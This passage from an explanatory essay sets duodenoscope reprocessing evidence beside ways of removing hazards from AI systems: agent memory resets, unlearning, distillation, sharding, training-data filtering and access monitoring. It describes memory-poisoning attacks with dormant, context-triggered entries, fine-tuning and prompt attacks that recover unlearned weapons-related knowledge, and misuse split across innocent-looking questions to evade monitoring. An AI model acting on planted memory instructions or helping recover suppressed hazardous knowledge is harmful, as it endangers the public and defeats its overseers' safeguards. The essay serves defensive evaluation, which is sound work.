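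Software updates can clear processor memory or keep caches separate, but an agent's memory has no equally simple fix. Some systems screen text as it enters the memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten families of models and found such filters much less effective against attacks more complicated than directly planting a bad entry, such as an entry that takes effect only in a certain context. Restarting with an empty memory, or with one saved before the agent read anything suspect, is more dependable. A tester who can't do that should run many later sessions on varied subjects, because a dormant instruction may have no effect on the first few.

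### What NIST accepts as proof of erasure

NIST's Special Publication 800-88 is the main American guidance on erasing storage media. The current revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, September 2025), replaced the 2014 version and distinguishes three methods. Clearing protects against someone recovering data through the device's ordinary interface. Purging also protects against recovery in an advanced laboratory, and the device may still be reusable. Destroying protects against laboratory recovery too, but makes the device unusable.

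The July 2025 draft asks for two checks after any of these. Verification means confirming that the erasure finished and reported no errors. Validation means deciding whether the result is good enough for data this sensitive, given the method, the people who carried it out and the parts of the device it covered. If the answer is no, the organisation erases the device again by another technique or a stronger method. Someone then completes a certificate with the device's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the names of those who checked. (This "validation" is a judgement about one device after the event, unlike the validation of a cleaning procedure.)

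After a device is cleared or purged, nobody has to read back a sample of its contents unless the organisation requires it. *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), by the erasure software seller Jetico, confirms that the final version of the NIST guidelines keeps both checks and doesn't expect sampling.

NIST therefore accepts much the same evidence that hospitals use to release a duodenoscope, which is that someone has completed a procedure that others have shown to work. This makes more sense for a storage drive, because its built-in erase command can reach areas that the user can't and doesn't rely on a technician to brush behind a duodenoscope's elevator. NIST acknowledges in the draft that users still have to trust the manufacturer to have built the command properly.

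No single command erases all the notes of an agent that keeps them on a disk, in a memory service and in a shared calendar. A message that the reset finished without errors is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left, and the operator should still search all three for leftover notes.

The draft also assumes that an organisation already knows where its information is, and its scope excludes finding that information, which is often the hardest part for an agent.

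Other parts of the guidance apply well to context resets. The draft describes a drive with 1,024 GB of storage, of which the user can access only 900 GB. Overwriting those 900 GB may leave data in the rest, just as deleting a memory may leave its text in the raw database file.

According to the draft, destroying the encryption key may be the only way to purge data from cloud storage, where the customer can't touch the physical drives. This works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key, including any in a backup, is gone. Linera applies the same idea to an agent's memory. The certificate is also worth copying, with the hash of the image and a line for each store in the inventory.

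### What a reset cannot remove

A perfect reset returns an AI system to its state before the session, which includes everything the model learned in training. Suppose a user got the assistant to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The reset deletes the conversation and the notes, but the next user can ask the same questions and may get the same answers.

The paired comparison won't reveal this danger, because the fresh system has the same weights and will answer the same way. Testers have to measure the capability itself, and removing it requires changing the weights.

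Ameur and colleagues point out two other problems that no method of deleting stored memories can solve. The same information may also have come from a source that nobody asked to delete, and someone may have copied it out of the system before the reset.

Material can also move from the context into the weights. If a provider trains its next model on its logs, a contract from an earlier session may become part of that model, and removing it would then require unlearning. The operator needs to find out whether the provider trains on logs before giving the assistant any contracts.

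## What to do when removal cannot be shown

When a duodenoscope keeps failing its culture tests, or an unlearned model regains the removed knowledge after a few steps of training, the hospital or developer can repeat the removal procedure or try a stronger one. They can also change the design so that the hazard is easier to reach, discard the item after one use, or keep the hazard out from the start.

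For duodenoscopes, the later options mostly cost more. *Single-use versus reusable endoscopes in gastroenterology* (Zanganeh, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven economic studies. One, by Barakat and colleagues, estimated the cost of six approaches at an American academic hospital.

| Approach | Cost per use |
|---|---|
| One round of disinfection | $131 |
| Two rounds | $188 |
| Reusable duodenoscope with a disposable part | $251 |
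| Disinfection, then holding the duodenoscope until its culture is negative | $387 |
| Ethylene oxide gas | $644 |
| Fully disposable duodenoscope | $2,991 |

### Disinfecting twice

In August 2015, the FDA suggested extra measures for hospitals, including ethylene oxide sterilization and a second round of disinfection, though there was little evidence for any of them. By 2016, nearly 90% of American facilities in one survey had adopted at least one of the measures, according to Heuvelmans and colleagues. The most common, at 63%, was a second disinfection, which adds less than an hour.

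In *Randomized Comparison of 3 High-Level Disinfection and Sterilization Procedures for Duodenoscopes* (2017), Snyder and colleagues then tested two of the measures at a single hospital. They randomly assigned duodenoscopes to one round of disinfection, two rounds, or one round followed by ethylene oxide sterilization, and cultured the elevator and working channel before the next use.

| Result | One round | Two rounds | One round and gas |
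|---|---|---|---|
| Any growth | 16.1% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Ten or more colonies | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to test whether the extra treatment reduced multidrug-resistant bacteria, but the results couldn't show this because none of the 516 cultures grew any. The researchers stopped after three months. Only 3.2% of the patients' rectal swabs carried such bacteria, so perhaps 17 of the 516 procedures exposed a duodenoscope to them. Even if one in twenty of those duodenoscopes had stayed contaminated, the expected number of positive cultures would be below one.

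In the Olympus study, 21 of 25 samples from gas-sterilised duodenoscopes showed growth, the most of any group. Handling after sterilisation could explain this seemingly odd result. If most colonies come from contamination after the treatment, a count of all colonies is a poor measure of what the gas killed.

*A randomized trial of single versus double high-level disinfection of duodenoscopes* (2018), a larger study, compared one round of disinfection with two at four American hospitals. Staff sampled 45 instruments a total of 2,925 times. Some were linear echoendoscopes, which carry an ultrasound probe and also have an elevator. The second round made no difference at any hospital, although contamination rates differed significantly between hospitals. Staff recovered only eight high-concern organisms, too few to tell whether a second round removes them.

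All eight came from the elevators of only five instruments. One duodenoscope grew enterococci three times and *E. coli* on two of those occasions. We would expect this pattern if a few instruments harbour bacteria where the disinfectant hardly reaches. If so, disinfecting all 45 twice would do little, because 40 had no high-concern organisms and the second round would hardly reach the bacteria in the other five.

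### Soaking for longer

In *A comparative assessment of contamination rates in gastrointestinal endoscope reprocessing*, Chantarojanasiri, Rungrueangmaitree and colleagues (2025) randomised 752 endoscopes in Bangkok, 444 of them duodenoscopes, to sterilisation or disinfection. Cultures were positive for 5.9% after sterilisation and 7.2% after disinfection. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.3 percentage points runs from about 2 points in favour of disinfection to 5 points in favour of sterilisation.

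Despite their different names, both treatments used peracetic acid at the same concentration and room temperature, for ten minutes in one group and five in the other. The trial therefore provides evidence about doubling the soak time, but almost none about ethylene oxide. The laboratory also had no neutraliser, so leftover peracetic acid may have killed some bacteria in the samples from both groups.

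The same team tested the endoscopes for ATP after disinfection. With a cut-off taken from earlier work, the test flagged 59.2% of the endoscopes that grew bacteria and 60.3% of those that didn't, so a hospital that used these readings to decide which endoscopes to disinfect again would do no better than choosing at random.

Ethylene oxide has better evidence from outbreaks. In Illinois and at several other hospitals, new cases stopped after staff began using the gas. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Snyder's result, because an instrument involved in an outbreak probably carries far more bacteria than the average one, and the gas may reach some that a liquid can't. But the hospitals often made other changes at the same time, and at one of them the bacterium came back four months after gas treatment.

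On this evidence, routine double disinfection is hard to justify. A second round makes sense if someone may have missed a step in the first, and gas is worth trying on an instrument that has already failed. After either treatment, the instrument still needs further tests before it can be trusted.

Repeating an unlearning method has a similar weakness. If the first run lowered the model's score but left the knowledge in the weights, a second run may lower the score further without removing the knowledge, so the developer should use a relearning test to judge the second run.

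### Replacing the brush in Rotterdam

If bacteria survive because people can't clean the instrument properly, a machine might do better. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested this with AquaTYPHOON, which drives pulses of water and air through the channels for five minutes, without brushes or detergent. The study used eight duodenoscopes, all of one Pentax model with disposable end caps.

During two years of manual cleaning, 72 of 333 cultures (21.6%) grew organisms from the gut or mouth. With machine cleaning in the first half of 2024, 16 of 100 did. The researchers had decided in advance to call the machine non-inferior if they could rule out a contamination rate more than 5 percentage points higher than with manual cleaning. The machine's rate was 5.6 points lower, but the 90% confidence interval extended to 6.8 points higher, so they didn't show non-inferiority for this main outcome. They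 did show it for gut bacteria alone, which fell from 14.4% to 9% of cultures, with an upper limit of 3.9 points higher.

The individual species changed more than the totals. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fell from 23 cultures to none and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* from 16 to none. *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, which lives in water as well as in the gut, rose from one to seven. Only two of the 100 cultures in the machine period grew any other gut bacteria. The team found *S. maltophilia* in the drain of the sink where staff cleaned the duodenoscopes, though they thought splashing from the drain was an unlikely source.

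The before-and-after comparison does not establish that the machine removed patients' bacteria well and that something in the room added new ones, because other things changed between the two periods. Before the second period began, the hospital inspected every duodenoscope's channels, sent those that needed repair to the manufacturer, put each duodenoscope through four consecutive cleaning cycles, and confirmed a negative culture. During the manual period, a duodenoscope that failed a research culture could stay in use and fail again, so one persistent colony could be counted many times. The repairs and the negative starting cultures might explain much of the improvement.

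About one in six cultures from an instrument with a disposable cap still grew gut or mouth organisms after the instrument was cleaned with a new method.

### Disposable parts

In August 2019, the FDA advised hospitals to begin moving to duodenoscopes that are easier to reprocess or need no reprocessing, and ordered the makers of models with disposable end caps to measure contamination. In April 2022, it told hospitals to complete the move. Studies suggested that users could follow the new models' instructions.

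The 1.1% contamination rate for Fujifilm's new model supported the change. But that rate and the higher rates for older models come from separate studies at different times, and one manufacturer's result may not apply to another's design.

The Canadian trial by Forbes and colleagues is better evidence because it randomised patients. Contamination was 11.2% with the standard model and 3.8% with a disposable elevator cap, a relative risk of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.75). The FDA lists the standard model as having a disposable end cap, so it was already partly improved, and the trial seems to have tested the added benefit of making the elevator disposable too.

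However, three duodenoscopes in each group had contamination around the elevator, where the new design should help most. Nearly all the difference came from the instrument channel, with 22 contaminated samples in the standard group and six in the other. Perhaps removing the cap also makes the end of the channel easier to clean. The two worst standard duodenoscopes may also explain some of the difference, because without them that group's rate would be 6.7%. Dropping the worst instruments from only one group isn't fair, but with nine duodenoscopes in one group and eight in the other, a couple of bad ones can change the result a good deal.

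The Canadian site used the same disposable-elevator model that had a 21.6% contamination rate in Rotterdam. Canada's double disinfection and ATP screening probably account for part of the gap, as does Rotterdam's stricter definition, under which a single colony of mouth bacteria counted as contamination. But nobody has compared the two sites with one method.

Disposable parts haven't ended reports of infection either. Olympus offered its TJF-Q190V, which has a disposable end cap, as a free replacement for the model in the Rotterdam outbreak of 2012. Both the October 2025 notice about continued infections and the lawsuit that Martonicz describes concern the TJF-Q190V. Still, the case for a disposable part is stronger than for any other way to improve a reusable duodenoscope. The trial evidence favours it, and by Barakat's figures it costs about $120 more per use than ordinary disinfection.

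### Using a duodenoscope once

A new, sterile disposable duodenoscope can't carry bacteria from an earlier patient, but it has drawbacks in use. Tyldesley-Marshall, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic and Clinical Performance of Single-Use Versus Reusable Gastrointestinal Endoscopes*, pooled studies of the most-tested disposable model and found that doctors switched to a reusable one in 7% of procedures. In a small randomised trial, doctors needed fewer attempts to enter the duct with the disposable duodenoscope, but the reusable one gave better and steadier images.

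Whether the price is worth paying depends mostly on how often reusable duodenoscopes infect patients. Tyldesley-Marshall and colleagues found estimates from 0.01% to 0.8% for reusable endoscopes, and warn that hospitals miss or don't report many infections. At Barakat's prices, a disposable duodenoscope costs $2,860 more per procedure than one round of disinfection. If it prevents every transmitted infection, each infection avoided costs

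$2,860 ÷ 0.008 ≈ $360,000 at the highest estimate, and

$2,860 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ $29 million at the lowest.

A disposable part that halves the infection risk would cost about $30,000 per infection avoided at the highest estimate of that risk and $2.4 million at the lowest. The partly disposable design is therefore far better value at either end of the range.

The published economic studies differ just as widely. A Danish analysis put the cost of disposable duodenoscopes at $28,525 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or year in full health, which many health systems would accept. A Spanish one put the cost of using them in 10% of procedures at nearly €4 million per QALY. Four of the Danish analysis's five authors worked for Ambu, which makes a disposable duodenoscope.

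Zanganeh and colleagues object to several assumptions behind these results. Two of the studies assumed that nobody gets an infection after a procedure with a disposable duodenoscope, but the patient's own bacteria can still cause one, and a large American study found infections after 3.5% of such procedures. Another study assumed that a contaminated duodenoscope passes on resistant bacteria 31% of the time, but the reviewers couldn't find that number in its references.

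Disposable instruments also increase emissions and waste. Lübbert, Mutters and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable and single-use endoscopes*, cite an estimate that an ERCP with a disposable duodenoscope produces the equivalent of 36 to 72 kg of carbon dioxide, 24 to 47 times as much as one with a reusable instrument. Manufacturing accounts for over 90% of the disposable instrument's figure. Another study they cite estimates that if American hospitals used disposable instruments for every kind of endoscopy, their total endoscopy waste would rise by about 40%.

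A hospital could instead reserve disposable duodenoscopes for patients who carry resistant bacteria. Van der Ploeg, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Preprocedural screening for multidrug-resistant organisms in endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography*, measured how many patients that would be at one hospital in each of four countries. They found carriers in 10.8% of procedures in the Netherlands, 20.1% in the United States, 31.5% in Italy and 83.1% in India. In the Indian hospital this policy would come close to using disposable instruments for everyone. (Boston Scientific, which makes one, helped fund the study.)

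Lübbert and colleagues read the same data differently. They argue that hospitals usually don't know who carries resistant bacteria, so they have to reprocess every instrument well enough to use on any patient. They would keep disposable endoscopes for special cases, such as suspected Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (standard reprocessing doesn't reliably destroy the proteins that cause it), an outbreak that may have come from a reusable endoscope, or a weekend when nobody can clean one promptly. This seems the better policy for most hospitals, because a patient with ordinary *E. coli* can contaminate a duodenoscope too. The case for targeting carriers is stronger where carbapenem-resistant bacteria are common and the hospital can screen in time.

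A developer can easily discard a copy of a model after every task, but this removes only what that copy picked up during the task, because the next copy has the same weights.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

For hazards in the weights, a stronger procedure is distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealised version of unlearning. They took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never had it. The two then behaved alike, but a little further training brought the knowledge back in the model that had originally had it.

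They next trained a student with random starting weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The student learned the behaviour without the hidden capability, and it was much harder to retrain. This makes sense if unlearning has stopped the knowledge from affecting the outputs, because the student is trained only on those outputs.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

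new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the student starts from noise alone. More erasure makes the knowledge harder to recover and takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

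Those figures come from synthetic language and arithmetic tasks. The method also helped on WMDP, but it has not been shown to match full retraining there. Its success is also in some tension with work on subliminal learning, in which students picked up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers the teacher had written. That preference was much simpler than a laboratory skill, and it was visible in the teacher's behavior. Even so, a distilled student is a new model and needs its own relearning test.

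### Retraining only part of a model

SISA, the sharded method, makes removal faster by changing how the developer builds the model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) also divide each shard into slices and save a checkpoint before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before its slice was added and retrains that shard's sub-model from there. On two fairly simple datasets, unlearning with SISA was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining everything.

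How much it saves depends on where the forget set lies. With 20 shards and k documents scattered at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (19/20)^k

One document affects 5% of the shards, ten affect about 40%, and 300 affect practically all. A developer could avoid this by putting all the virology papers in one shard, but a developer who can identify the papers before training could also leave them out.

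Sharding also makes the model less useful. Each sub-model learns from a twentieth of the data, and combining 20 weak language models doesn't give the same result as training one on everything. That loss may be acceptable for a classifier that has to honour deletion requests, but it would be a large sacrifice for a general-purpose model.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide the weights instead of the data. During training, examples from the dangerous subject can change only a set of weights reserved for it, which the developer later deletes. This is fairly close to a duodenoscope with a disposable cap. They removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and recovering it took seven times as many training steps as after RMU. The method also tolerated mislabelled documents better than filtering did. The advantage may not hold in a model thousands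 of times larger.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the most direct way to keep a hazard out of a model. They filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A fast first check flagged documents, and a slower classifier read only those. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

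Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the removed subject and no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also remained resistant to training on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within a few dozen steps.

We should expect this resistance, because a filtered model was never trained on the material, which is the state other methods try to imitate. An attacker has to teach it the material rather than uncover it. This still takes a modest amount of compute. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training on those 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. Finding that much suitable text may be harder.

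Filtering training data does much less against someone who already has the removed text. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. The models could still read and reason about biology, and removing that general ability too would make them much less useful to ordinary biologists. A developer who gives a filtered model web access therefore has to control what it retrieves.

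The options differ greatly in cost. The table takes one full training run as 100%.

| Option | Compute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning again | Usually well under 1% | Further training may restore the knowledge |
| Retraining one of 20 shards | About 5% | The developer must have built the model in shards |
| Unlearning, erasing and distilling | 60 to 80% at the strongest setting | Most of the evidence comes from synthetic tasks |
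| Filtering before training | Less than 1% extra | The model can still use dangerous text in its prompt |
| Filtering after the model exists | Over 100% | The same, and the developer pays for training twice |

Developers planning a new model should probably filter the most dangerous subjects out of its training data, even if they expect unlearning to improve. Filtering takes little effort before training, but fixing a mistake found afterward means repeating the whole training run.

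### Living with what remains

When none of these options is available soon enough, the developer can restrict who uses the model and monitor what they do with it. Hospitals do something similar when they put a duodenoscope back into use before its culture result is known, and plan to trace the patients it was used on if the result is positive.

Restricting access to a model works only if the weights stay secret, approved users don't share their accounts, and nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model. The last condition matters because fine-tuning is often the quickest way to bring back suppressed knowledge. Publishing the weights permanently removes these protections.

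Monitoring depends on someone being able to recognise misuse and act before it does harm. A user could spread a dangerous project over fifty innocent-looking questions, or ask for help with a step that vaccine researchers also need. In a hospital, staff must be able to find exposed patients, and an infection must stand out. The Paris team wrote to exposed patients who had gone home, and none replied.

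Two imperfect safeguards can be much better than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If access controls stop 90% of attackers and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. But an attacker who steals the model's weights avoids both safeguards. If 2% of attackers could do that, the combined failure rate would be about 3%, and better monitoring could not bring it below 2%.

### Releasing a duodenoscope

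Suppose a culture from a duodenoscope grew one colony of *Klebsiella*. Staff found no lapse in procedure, reprocessed the scope and cultured it again, and the second culture was clean. A patient needs an ERCP tomorrow.

By the earlier calculation, a duodenoscope that fails one culture and passes the next still has a one-in-three chance of being contaminated. The risk to the patient also depends on how often a contaminated duodenoscope makes someone ill. Barakat and colleagues assumed that it passes on resistant bacteria 30% of the time and that half of those patients fall ill, or 15% in all. These figures are weak, but they give a risk of illness of about 5%, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary duodenoscope with one clean culture.

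A disposable duodenoscope would lower the risk further. Doctors would have to switch to a reusable one about 7% of the time, so the risk of a transmitted infection would be roughly 0.03%.

If the hospital is wrong, the harm could be severe. In the economic models, 19% to 43% of patients with resistant infections are assumed to die of them. The hospital should therefore set the suspect duodenoscope aside and use another reusable one with a good record. If it has none, it should pay for a disposable one. Compared with using the suspect instrument, that costs about $57,000 per infection avoided, much less than in routine use. Meanwhile, staff should inspect the suspect duodenoscope's channels with a borescope and send it to the manufacturer if they find damage or it fails again.

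The doctor should use the suspect duodenoscope if there is no other instrument, the patient has a blocked, infected bile duct, and waiting or transferring the patient is clearly more dangerous than a 5% risk of infection. The patient should know about the risk, and the ward should know which *Klebsiella* grew in the culture from the instrument and which antibiotics kill it.

### Releasing a model

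Suppose a company has used unlearning to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a model and wants to publish the weights. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. The unlearned model scores 27%, or 34% under the best prompt attack. Brief fine-tuning raises its score to 57%. These numbers are close to what Che and colleagues measured for RMU, an unlearning method. A smaller model that the company trained on filtered data reaches 31% after the same fine-tuning.

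The fine-tuned model scores 32 points above guessing and the filtered one scores only 6 above, so most of the recovered score probably comes from knowledge that unlearning left behind. The comparison isn't perfect, because a larger model may also learn faster from the same examples. The result could also understate the remaining knowledge, since a more skilful attacker might get past 57%. Nobody knows how well the test predicts how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon in practice.

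If the company is wrong about the removal, many people could die, and it couldn't recall the weights after publishing them. It should not publish them unless the relearning result changes, even if the model passes further multiple-choice tests.

Offering the model through the company's own servers, without fine-tuning, is a closer decision. The prompt attack reached only 34%, but someone may find a better one after release. Since fine-tuning has usually recovered at least as much as the best prompts, the company should plan as if users will eventually get a model that reaches 57%. If its biology experts think such a model would give real help with a weapon, it should keep the model in-house and either distil it or retrain on filtered data. If they think the help would be small, it can offer the model to vetted customers, keep logs, and decide in advance what findings would lead it to withdraw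 access.
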